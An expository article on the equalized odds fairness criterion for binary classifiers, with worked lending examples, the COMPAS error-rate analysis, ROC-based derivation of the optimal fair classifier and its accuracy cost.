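# Equalized odds in binary classification: the optimal fair classifier and its accuracy cost

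## What does equalized odds require?

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are rules that make a yes/no prediction about a person. A classifier meets it when wrongful yeses and wrongful nos each occur at the same rate in every group defined by a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. If a bank uses a classifier to decide on loans, for instance, women who would repay must have the same chance of approval as men who would repay, and women who would default must have the same chance as men who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named the criterion and gave it its usual form in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The most accurate classifier available usually doesn't meet the criterion, so adopting equalized odds means changing some decisions and usually making more errors, with the increase depending on how the groups differ.

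### Two groups, two tables

Suppose a lender wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. The features, X, are the facts it has about each applicant, such as income, debts and payment history. The label, Y, is 1 if the applicant repays (a positive label) and 0 if the applicant defaults (a negative label). The group, A, is the value of the sensitive attribute, which is 1 or 0 when there are two groups. The classifier uses the features, and sometimes the group, to produce a prediction, Ŷ, which is also 1 or 0. Many classifiers first give each applicant a score, which is higher when repayment looks more likely, and then predict repayment for everyone whose score is above some threshold.

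Suppose the lender checks a classifier, K, against 200 past applicants, 100 from each group, whose outcomes are on record. In group 1, 60 applicants repaid, and in group 0, 40 did. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the base rates. Sorting each group's applicants by label and prediction gives a four-cell confusion table for each group.

Group 1, classifier K:

| | Predicted to repay | Predicted to default | Total |
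|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 45 (true positives) | 15 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Defaulted | 10 (false positives) | 30 (true negatives) | 40 |

Group 0, classifier K:

| | Predicted to repay | Predicted to default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 30 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Defaulted | 6 (false positives) | 54 (true negatives) | 60 |

Two rates summarise each table, each calculated within a single row. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers predicted to repay. It is 45/60 = 75% in group 1 and 30/40 = 75% in group 0. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters predicted to repay. It is 10/40 = 25% in group 1 but 6/60 = 10% in group 0. Some authors prefer the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of repayers predicted to default. It equals 1 minus the TPR, so two groups have equal FNRs exactly when they have equal TPRs.

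### The definition

Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds as a conditional independence: Ŷ and A must be independent given Y. In words, once we know whether a person repays, learning that person's group must tell us nothing further about the prediction. The group may still be correlated with the prediction overall, but only by way of the label. When label, group and prediction each take two values, the definition reduces to two equations:

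P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0), which is equal TPR, and

One requirement of equalized odds is that the false positive rate (FPR) be the same in both groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0).

With more than two groups, each equation must hold across all of them. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) calls this condition "separation", because the label separates the group from the prediction, meaning that the two are independent given the label.

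Equalized odds depends only on the joint distribution of labels, groups and predictions, not on the features or the inner workings of the classifier. Hardt and colleagues call such a criterion oblivious. An outsider who can count the eight cells of the two tables can therefore check it, even if the classifier is a trade secret. The drawback is that two classifiers with the same eight counts either both satisfy the criterion or both violate it, however differently they arrive at their predictions.

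Classifier K satisfies the first equation but violates the second, since defaulters in group 1 get a loan two and a half times as often as defaulters in group 0. It meets a weaker criterion from the same paper, equal opportunity, which requires only that the TPR be equal. The argument for requiring only this is that the people with a positive label, here those who would repay the loan, are often the ones with a claim to the good outcome. Equal opportunity gives them the same chance of a loan in both groups and does not restrict how defaulters are treated.

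The lender could make K satisfy equalized odds in two ways. One is to approve nine more of the defaulters in group 0, which raises their FPR from 10% to 25%. The resulting classifier, M, meets the criterion but makes 25 errors in group 0, up from 16. The other is to predict better in group 1, cutting the false positives there from 10 to 4 without rejecting any more repayers. Hardt and colleagues count it as a merit of their criterion that it gives the decision maker, who can collect better data, a reason to do so for the group it predicts badly, though better data may not exist.

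### Comparison with demographic parity

An older criterion, demographic parity, requires a classifier to predict positive for the same share of each group, regardless of the labels. The table below compares L, a classifier that satisfies demographic parity, with K, M and a perfect predictor.

| Classifier | Group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | TPR | FPR | Share of group approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
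| K | 1 | 45 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| K | 0 | 30 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 75% | 10% | 36% |
| L | 1 | 42 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| L | 0 | 32 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| M | 1 | 45 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| M | 0 | 30 of 40 | 15 of 60 | 75% | 25% | 45% |
| Perfect | 1 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Perfect | 0 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 100% | 0% | 40% |

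Classifier L satisfies demographic parity because it approves half of each group. It fails equal opportunity because it approves 80% of repayers in group 0 but 70% in group 1. It therefore also fails equalized odds, which additionally requires equal FPRs, while L's are 30% and 20%. Demographic parity even allows careful selection in one group and a lottery in the other. If the lender kept L for group 1 and approved 50 people at random from group 0, it would expect to approve 20 repayers and 30 defaulters in group 0, and the approval rates would still match. This is one of Hardt and colleagues' two main objections to demographic parity. Equalized odds rules out this arrangement because a lottery gives repayers and defaulters the same chance of approval and L does not.

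Their other objection to demographic parity is that it rules out the perfect predictor. That predictor has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates. But it approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, which demographic parity forbids. To equalise the approval rates, a lender with perfect foresight would have to turn away repayers in group 1, lend to defaulters in group 0, or both, making at least 20 deliberate errors among the 200 applicants. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, accepts this point but does not conclude that demographic parity is always the worse choice. He argues that where past mistreatment explains the difference in base rates, the current rates may be a poor guide to what people are due.

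It is tempting to read equalized odds as a stricter version of demographic parity, and Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the user guide of an open-source Python library for fairness assessment, describes it that way. This is a mistake, because neither criterion implies the other. Write π₁ and π₀ for the two base rates. The share of a group that the classifier predicts positive is

π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

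with that group's own values filled in. If equalized odds holds, the TPR and FPR are common to both groups, and subtracting one share from the other leaves

(π₁ − π₀) × (TPR − FPR).

For classifier M, the gap is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, the difference between 55% and 45% in the table. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier's predictions give no information about who repays.

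Useless classifiers can satisfy equalized odds. A lender that approves everybody has a TPR and an FPR of 100% in both groups, and one that refuses everybody has 0% for both. Approving each applicant on a coin toss gives 50% for both. All three classifiers also satisfy demographic parity, but they are right about only about half of the 200 applicants. Since equalized odds can always be satisfied, the practical problem is to find the best classifier that satisfies it.

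Hardt and colleagues write that equalized odds enforces equally high accuracy in all groups. This is true for repayers and defaulters separately, but not necessarily for the overall share of correct predictions, because groups can have different proportions of repayers. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% in both groups. In group 1, it classifies 54 of 60 repayers and 28 of 40 defaulters correctly, for an overall accuracy of 82%. In group 0, it classifies 36 of 40 repayers and 42 of 60 defaulters correctly, for an overall accuracy of 78%.

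### Approximate equality

Exact equality is a property of whole populations, which nobody observes. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a very small sample. If one group contains two repayers and the other three, the TPR can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the two rates can be equal only at 0 or 1. Even when a larger sample shows equal rates, the population rates almost certainly still differ a little.

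They therefore work with an approximate version. With a tolerance δ (they write α), a classifier meets it if

|TPR₁ − TPR₀| ≤ δ and |FPR₁ − FPR₀| ≤ δ,

so that the larger of the two gaps decides. Classifier K passes only if δ is at least 0.15, because of its FPRs, while L passes at 0.10. By this measure the classifier that meets equal opportunity exactly is further from equalized odds than the one that misses both criteria.

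Woodworth and colleagues compare rates within each label and group rather than shares of the whole population. If the repayers in a small minority made up 1% of all applicants, a lender could refuse all of them and change the population shares by at most 0.01, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. Comparing TPRs would reveal the refusals because the minority's TPR would be zero. This comparison requires enough data on the rarest combination of label and group. In their test for violations, the sample size that guarantees a reliable answer is inversely proportional to the frequency of that combination, and halving the tolerance quadruples the required sample size.

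Software packages measure the gap differently. Fairlearn's standard function returns the larger of the TPR and FPR differences, as above, or optionally their mean. AIF360 has a measure that averages the two signed differences, so it can be 0 even when equalized odds does not hold, although a value of 0 is documented as indicating equality of odds. For example, if the TPR is 80% in group 1 and 70% in group 0, and the FPR is 20% in group 1 and 30% in group 0, the differences cancel and the average is 0, even though group 0's repayers do worse than group 1's and its defaulters do better.

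### The ROC curve

So far each classifier has had one fixed threshold. Moving the threshold changes both rates, since a lower one accepts more repayers and more defaulters. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every combination of the two rates that a given score makes possible. Suppose classifier K uses a score from 1 to 4, and the 100 applicants in group 1 are distributed as follows.

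| Score | Repaid | Defaulted | Scores approved | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 4 only | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | 21 | 8 | 3 and 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 2 to 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 6 | 20 | all | 100% | 100% |

The curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nobody gets a loan. It climbs steeply to (5%, 40%), since nearly everyone with a score of 4 repays, and less steeply to (25%, 75%), where K operates. It then flattens through (50%, 90%) and ends in the top right corner, where everybody gets a loan. The more the curve bulges towards the top left, the better the score separates repayers from defaulters. A common summary is the area under the curve, which is about 0.81 here. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly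 chosen defaulter, with ties counting half. A score unrelated to repayment would give a straight diagonal between the two corners and an area of 0.5.

Each group has its own ROC curve, and a classifier appears on the plot as one point per group. Equalized odds holds when the points coincide, and equal opportunity holds when they are at the same height. K's points, (25%, 75%) and (10%, 75%), satisfy equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because their false positive rates differ by 15 percentage points. A perfect predictor puts both groups in the top left corner. Approving everybody or nobody puts both groups at one end of the diagonal, and the coin toss puts them at its midpoint.

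### Where the criterion came from

Much of the public interest in group error rates goes back to May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). This is a commercial score, sold by the company Northpointe, that courts in several American states used to judge how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with their criminal records over the next two years. It reported these error rates:

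| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, but did not re-offend (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled lower risk, yet did re-offend (FNR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |

With COMPAS, a positive label means a new arrest, which is the bad outcome, so a false positive hurts the defendant, whereas in the loan example a false negative hurts the applicant. The chapter *Classification* in the textbook by Barocas and colleagues warns that this reversal often causes confusion.

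ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* provides the underlying counts, treating every score above "low" as a prediction of re-offending. Among defendants who did not re-offend, 805 of 1,795 black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants had such a score, so the FPRs differ by 21 percentage points. The TPRs are 72% for black defendants and 52% for white defendants, a difference of 20 points. COMPAS would therefore pass the approximate criterion only with a tolerance above 0.21. Black defendants were more likely to get a higher-risk label whether or not they re-offended. Northpointe disputed the analysis and defended the score as equally predictive for both groups.

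The same counts imply base rates of about 51% for black and 39% for white defendants, but these are too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not re-offended. This left 998 surplus re-offenders in the file and raised the overall two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake removes only re-offenders, so it does not change the FPR, which is a share of the people who did not re-offend. The FNR changes little, so the evidence that COMPAS violates equalized odds still holds.

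ProPublica modelled its tables on a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, which had already compared error rates by race for a different risk score among 532 men in a work-release programme. ProPublica did not use the term "equalized odds". The paper by Hardt and colleagues followed in October 2016. It does not cite ProPublica, and its main case study is about credit scores.

That same month, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) proposed a similar notion, developed independently, in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. They called it "disparate mistreatment". They cite ProPublica and test their method on its data. A classifier is free of disparate mistreatment if its misclassification rates are the same for all groups, and they list five rates that could be compared: the overall error rate, the FPR, the FNR, and the shares of wrong predictions among people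 predicted positive and among people predicted negative. Requiring both equal FPR and equal FNR gives equalized odds. They think the choice of which rate to prioritize depends on whom the mistake harms. They suggest the FPR for pretrial detention, since jailing an innocent person may be worse than releasing a guilty one, and the FNR for loans, where it is the share of deserving applicants the lender rejects.

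They give an example in which police decide whether to stop six fictitious pedestrians, three men and three women. Two people in each group carry a weapon. One of the three classifiers they compare stops one armed person and the only unarmed person in each group. Its TPR is 50% and its FPR is 100% for both men and women, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly, even though it makes the right decision about only two of the six people.

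## Why does the most accurate classifier usually break it?

The most accurate classifier estimates how likely each person is to have a positive label and applies the same threshold to everyone. In most populations, these probabilities are distributed differently in each group, so a single threshold produces different true-positive and false-positive rates.

### Predicting the likelier label

The probability that an applicant with features x in group a will repay is η = P(Y = 1 | x, a). Approving this applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − η and refusing is a mistake with probability η, so the lender should approve when η is above 1/2 and refuse when it is below. At exactly 1/2, the two choices are equally good. One applicant's decision doesn't affect another's, so making the better choice for each person also minimizes the expected number of errors overall. This rule is the unconstrained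 optimum, also called the Bayes-optimal classifier.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, write the error rate of any classifier in a form that makes this visible. If f is the probability with which the classifier approves a given applicant, the error rate is

E[η] + E[f × (1 − 2η)].

The first term is the error rate of a lender that refuses everyone, since refusing anyone who would have repaid is a mistake. Approving an applicant who repays with probability η adds 1 − 2η, which reduces the total only if η exceeds 1/2.

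Even the most accurate classifier makes errors, at a rate of E[min(η, 1 − η)], the average chance that the more likely label is wrong. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity, the Bayes error, as the benchmark for trained models, because no model with the same features can have a lower error rate.

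Classifier K from the lending example already follows the rule in group 1. Of the 29 applicants with a score of 3, 21 repaid (72%), while 9 of the 19 with a score of 2 did (47%), so approving applicants who score 3 or 4 gives the fewest errors possible with this score.

A threshold of 1/2 assumes that both kinds of error are equally costly. If a false positive costs c₁ and a false negative costs c₂, approval has the lower expected cost when (1 − η) × c₁ is less than η × c₂, which means when

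η > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) scale the costs of a false positive and a false negative to add up to 1, so the threshold equals the cost of a false positive. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as on turning away a good applicant should require an 80% chance of repayment. If the costs are the same in both groups, both groups have the same threshold.

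### Why a lower base rate demands stronger evidence

The probability η depends on the group's base rate and on what the features show about the individual. Bayes' rule separates the two. With π for the group's base rate,

η / (1 − η) = π / (1 − π) × P(x | Y = 1, a) / P(x | Y = 0, a).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more probable the applicant's features are among the repayers of the group than among its defaulters. Since η exceeds 1/2 when the left side exceeds 1, the unconstrained optimum approves an applicant when

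likelihood ratio > (1 − π) / π.

The cutoff is 1 at a base rate of 50%, 4 at 20% and 19 at 5%. If no combination of features is 19 times as common among repayers as among defaulters, the most accurate classifier refuses everyone in a group with a 5% base rate, so the TPR for that group is zero. Unequal error costs multiply the cutoff in every group by the same factor, t / (1 − t), where t is the probability threshold.

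Equalized odds does not depend on the base rates, but the unconstrained optimum uses them in every decision.

### An example with different base rates

In this example, two groups of equal size have base rates of 50% (group 1) and 20% (group 0). The lender has a single feature, x. In both groups, x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters. The feature is therefore equally informative in both groups, and only the base rates differ.

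For these distributions the likelihood ratio is e²ˣ. The lender should therefore approve when x exceeds ½ ln((1 − π)/π), which is 0 in group 1 and ½ ln 4 = 0.693 in group 0. An applicant with x = 0.5 has a 73% chance of repaying in group 1 but only a 40% chance in group 0, so they get a loan only in group 1. With a feature cutoff of c, the TPR is Φ(1 − c) and the FPR is Φ(−1 − c), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

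| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Likelihood-ratio cutoff | 1 | 4 |
| Feature cutoff | 0 | 0.693 |
| TPR | 84.1% | 62.1% |
| FPR | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| Error rate | 15.9% | 11.2% |

The average error rate is 13.5%, the lowest that this feature allows. But the TPRs differ by 22 percentage points and the FPRs by 11, so the classifier meets approximate equalized odds only if the tolerance is at least 0.221. The lender refuses 38% of the repayers in group 0 and 16% of those in group 1, even though it makes fewer mistakes about group 0 overall. It makes fewer mistakes there because most people in group 0 default, so even refusing all of them would give an error rate of only 20%. Using the same feature cutoff for both groups would equalise the TPRs and FPRs, because repayers have the same feature distribution in both groups and so do defaulters, but the classifier would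 be somewhat less accurate.

Collecting more records of the same kind would not close the gap. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a lower bound for the case where the lender uses η itself as a score. They take the average score for each combination of group and label, measure its distance from the average score of everyone with that label, and average these distances over the population. The result is at least

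(variation in base rates) × (share of the label's variance left unexplained),

where the first factor is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall one. In the example this is 0.15 × 0.43, or about 0.06 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. The bound falls to zero if the base rates are equal or if the features and group predict the label perfectly. Liu and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on growing samples from the Adult dataset, which has census-style records on 48,842 people and the task of predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's loss fell as the sample grew, but the gap did not shrink.

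### Features that predict better in one group

Error rates can also differ because the features are more informative about one group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a group by its risk distribution, which is the distribution of η among its members. The mean of this distribution is the base rate. Informative features spread the distribution out, moving most people's η towards 0 or 1, while uninformative ones leave it bunched around the base rate. Two groups with the same base rate can therefore have very different error rates under the same threshold.

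Better features can only partly offset a lower base rate. Suppose the means for repayers and defaulters in group 0 of the example above were 2.94 standard deviations apart instead of 2. The unconstrained optimum would then have a TPR of 84.1% in both groups and satisfy equal opportunity. It would still violate equalized odds, because the FPR would be 2.6% in group 0 and 15.9% in group 1.

In the Broward County data, base rates seem to matter more than predictability. Corbett-Davies and Goel used the COMPAS file to estimate each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence, so a positive label is again the bad outcome. About 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested for one. The area under the ROC curve was almost the same for black defendants (0.76) and white defendants (0.75), yet a common threshold of 25% gave black defendants a much higher FPR.

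They then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse by pooling low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average risk. The FPRs became equal only once the area under the curve for black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. This weakens the argument by Hardt and colleagues that equalising error rates rewards better data, at least for a rule that constrains only FPRs. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy this way, because a score so close to chance has a TPR not far above its FPR, and the TPRs of the two groups would probably no longer match.

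### Infra-marginality

Economists and statisticians call the general phenomenon infra-marginality. The marginal people are those whose η is at the threshold, and a common threshold treats them the same in every group. But error rates also depend on people far from the threshold. The TPR is the sum of η over the people the classifier approves, divided by the sum of η over the whole group. The FPR is the same fraction with 1 − η in place of η. Both rates depend on the group's whole distribution of η, so they usually differ between groups whose distributions differ.

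Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) illustrate this in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* with hypothetical police officers who search any driver at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying it, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches therefore find contraband 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for black drivers, even though the officers apply the same threshold to both.

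Error rates behave the same way. If half the drivers in each group belong to the riskier type, the officers search 20% of white drivers and 34% of black drivers among those who carry nothing. The base rate is 38% for white drivers and about 26% for black drivers, so the group with the lower base rate has the higher FPR, the reverse of the lending example. Black drivers have the higher FPR because half of the riskier black drivers carry nothing, compared with a quarter of the riskier white drivers.

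It is equally hard to infer thresholds from observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. Red drivers face the lower threshold in one situation, and blue drivers do in the other. Simoiu and colleagues credit Ayres (2002) with the first detailed discussion of this problem. They also analyzed 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the problem can make the usual tests for discrimination misleading in practice.

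The expanded 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives a medical example. It estimates the risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race, using a national health survey of about 15,000 American adults. The suggested rule is to screen anyone with a risk of at least 1.5%. Diabetes is only slightly more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%), but under this rule doctors would screen 79% of the Asian Americans who don't have diabetes and 67% of the white Americans who don't.

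### When the most accurate classifier already complies

A theorem in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* makes "usually" precise. Suppose the threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1 and each group's risk distribution has a density, so no single value of η is shared by a positive fraction of the group. Then for almost every collection of risk distributions, no optimal policy has equal FPRs, so none satisfies equalized odds. Exceptions exist, but the probability of drawing one at random from a continuous range of distributions is zero. The theorem sets no minimum size for the violation, which could be well within any reasonable tolerance.

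Perfect prediction is one exception. Identical risk distributions are another, because every threshold then gives both groups the same rates. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, study distributions of data that they call ideal, on which the optimal classifier is exactly fair whatever the costs of the two errors. For one feature that is normal within each group and label, they show that a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity if and only if three quantities match across the groups:

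- the distance between the means for positives and negatives, divided by the standard deviation among positives;
- the ratio of the standard deviations among positives and negatives;
- the base-rate odds, π / (1 − π).

The same conditions guarantee both equalized odds and demographic parity, and they can hold even when the feature is distributed differently in each group. If the feature in group 0 had a mean of 7 for repayers and 3 for defaulters, with a standard deviation of 2, the standardised distance would be 2, the same as for means of +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1. With equal base rates, the optimum would be fair even though the two groups' raw values hardly overlap. The base-rate example meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the odds are 1 in group 1 and 0.25 in group 0.

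When the costs are fixed in advance, the conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. If the score is coarse, the most accurate classifier can satisfy equalized odds without them. In group 1 of the original lending example, the likelihood ratios for scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 8, 1.75, 0.6 and 0.2. Another group could have a base rate of 40% instead of 60%, with its repayers and defaulters spread over the scores in the same proportions as in group 1. Its likelihood-ratio cutoff would be 1.5 instead of 0.67, but no score has a ratio between those values, so the most accurate classifier would approve scores of 3 and 4 in both groups, with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25% in each. These rates might not match if the costs were different. If defaults were expensive enough to raise the probability threshold to 60%, the cutoffs would be 1 in group 1 and 2.25 in the other group, and applicants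 with a score of 3 would get loans only in group 1.

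## Which error rates can two groups share, and when must decisions be randomised?

When the unconstrained optimum violates equalized odds, the lender needs a pair of error rates that both groups can share. Hardt and colleagues find this pair on the ROC plot. They work out which points each group can reach, then choose the point with the fewest errors among those both can reach. Reaching that point often requires deciding some of a group's cases at random.

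### What one group can reach

With a single threshold, a group can only be at a point on its ROC curve. A randomised classifier can reach other points by choosing between two thresholds with a weighted coin flip. Its TPR and FPR are weighted averages of the rates at the two thresholds, so the group's point lies on the straight line between the two thresholds' points. In group 1 of the lending example, approving only applicants who score 4 gives an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 40%, and approving those who score 3 or 4 gives an FPR of 25% and a TPR of 75%. A lender that uses each rule half the time gets an FPR of 15% and a TPR of 57.5%. In effect, it approves everyone who scores 4 and a random half of those who score 3.

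The lender can also mix a threshold with approving everybody or nobody, which moves the point down towards the diagonal. Together, these mixtures cover the whole area between the ROC curve and the diagonal. If the curve has a dent, mixing the thresholds on either side fills it in, so the upper edge of the area is the curve's convex hull. The curve of the best possible score, η, has no dents because its slope at any threshold is the likelihood ratio there, which falls as the threshold falls. Reversing predictions would give points below the diagonal, but for each of those, a coin toss with a suitable bias makes fewer errors.

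When the score is continuous, two thresholds are enough to reach any point in the area. The lender approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and gives everyone in between the same chance. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use a different recipe that also works for coarse scores. They start from a classifier on the edge of the area and replace a share λ of its decisions with coin flips that ignore the features and approve with probability p. The new rates are

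(1 − λ) × TPR + λp and (1 − λ) × FPR + λp.

Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap between TPR and FPR is multiplied by 1 − λ, so the target point determines λ and then p.

### What both groups can reach

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the candidates are the points in the overlap of the two areas. At each FPR, the upper edge of the overlap follows whichever group's curve is lower. Hardt and colleagues describe this edge as, in effect, the ROC curve of the fair classifiers. The fair optimum is the point on it that minimises the error rate,

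P(Y = 0) × FPR + P(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR).

Hardt and colleagues' formula for this step leaves out the weights P(Y = 0) and P(Y = 1), so it gives the fewest errors only if positive and negative labels are equally common or the user has already built the weights into the costs. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) derive the weighted version in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*.

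The weights can matter a lot. Points with the same error rate lie on a straight line with slope P(Y = 0) / P(Y = 1). If 20% of all applicants repay, the slope is 4, so raising the FPR by one percentage point is worthwhile only if it raises the TPR by at least four points. Under the unweighted formula, a one-point rise in the TPR would be enough. As the lender moves along the edge from the bottom left corner, the error rate falls to its minimum and then rises, so a simple numerical search finds the optimum.

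### Starting from yes/no predictions

Sometimes the lender has only the yes/no answers of a finished classifier and no score. The only thing it can then adjust is how often to follow each answer. For each group, let u be the chance of a loan for applicants the classifier approves, and v the chance for applicants it refuses. This gives four probabilities for two groups. The new rates in a group are

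TPR′ = u × TPR + v × (1 − TPR) and FPR′ = u × FPR + v × (1 − FPR).

As u and v range from 0 to 1, the group's point fills a polygon with four corners: refuse everyone, follow the classifier, approve everyone, and reverse every recommendation the classifier makes. The error rate and the two equalities are linear in the four probabilities, so finding the best fair combination is a linear programme, a standard problem that software solves quickly. The lender can calculate all the programme's coefficients from the eight cells of the two confusion tables. Morina and colleagues show that the problem remains linear with many groups and with a tolerance, which they define as a limit on the ratio between two groups' rates.

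Classifier K from the lending example has an FPR of 25% in group 1 and 10% in group 0, with a TPR of 75% in both. Group 1's polygon lies entirely inside group 0's, so the overlap is group 1's polygon. A linear function over a polygon always has its minimum at a corner, which leaves four candidates:

| Corner of the overlap | FPR | TPR | Expected errors among 200 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0% | 0% | 100 |
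| Group 1's current point | 25% | 75% | 50 |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| The reverse of group 1's current point | 75% | 25% | 150 |

The best choice is to leave group 1 as it is and move group 0 to an FPR of 25% and a TPR of 75%. Its two probabilities must satisfy

0.75u + 0.25v = 0.75 and 0.10u + 0.90v = 0.25,

which gives u = 94.2% and v = 17.3%. The lender turns away about one in seventeen of the group 0 applicants whom K would approve and lends to about one in six of those K would refuse. It expects 50 errors instead of K's 41. These are the error counts of classifier M. The extra approvals in M all went to defaulters, whom a lender can't single out in advance, but random changes in both directions produce the same rates on average.

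### Why the score and the group are enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that a lender with the full set of features can do no better than one that has only η and the group. From any classifier that satisfies equalized odds, however it uses the features, we can build a new one that uses only η and the group. The new classifier approves each person at random, with probability equal to the share of people with the same group and η whom the original approves.

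Suppose the original classifier approves homeowners and refuses tenants, and 40% of the group 1 applicants with η = 0.72 own their homes. The new classifier instead approves a random 40% of these applicants. Since η already accounts for home ownership, the homeowners and tenants are all 72% likely to repay. The random 40% therefore contain the same expected numbers of repayers and defaulters as the homeowners did. The same holds at every value of η, so each group keeps its TPR and FPR. The new classifier therefore satisfies equalized odds and has the same error rate as the original.

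An optimal fair classifier therefore needs only η and the group as inputs, though it may have to randomise its decisions. The same proof covers equal opportunity, demographic parity and any other criterion that depends only on labels, groups and predictions.

The proof requires η itself, not just yes/no answers. In group 1 of the lending example, the four-level score allows a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 50%, but mixing K's answers allows only 83.3%. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, show that a classifier trained under the constraint with all the features does at least as well as one made by adjusting the yes/no output of an unconstrained classifier, and often better. They note that this result is compatible with the proof, because η keeps information that the yes/no output loses.

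In practice nobody knows η, and the lender has to work with an estimate. Hardt and colleagues measure how far off it is by looking at the share of people above a threshold. They compare this share under the estimate and under η, and take the largest difference, d, over all thresholds, groups and labels. If every loss is between 0 and 1, the best fair classifier derived from the estimate has an expected loss of at most

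(loss of the fair optimum) + 2√2 × d.

With d = 0.01, the extra loss is at most 2.8 percentage points. For the plain error rate, the extra loss has a tighter bound of d. Replacing η with the estimate moves each point of a group's curve by at most d horizontally and d vertically, so the point d to the right of the old optimum and d below it still lies on or under both curves. Moving there adds at most P(Y = 0) × d + P(Y = 1) × d = d to the error rate. Because d is the largest difference in any group, it is large when a score is accurate for the majority but poor for a small minority.

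### An example with different predictability

In the base-rate example, the feature was equally informative about both groups. Here, it is less informative about group 0. The groups are the same size, and each has a base rate of 50%. The feature, x, is again normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Its means are +1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters in group 1, and +0.5 and −0.5 in group 0. The unconstrained optimum approves everyone with a positive x in both groups.

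| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, unconstrained | 84.1% | 69.1% | |
| FPR, unconstrained | 15.9% | 30.9% | |
| Error rate, unconstrained | 15.9% | 30.9% | 23.4% |
| TPR, fair optimum | 69.1% | 69.1% | |
| FPR, fair optimum | 30.9% | 30.9% | |
| Error rate, fair optimum | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |

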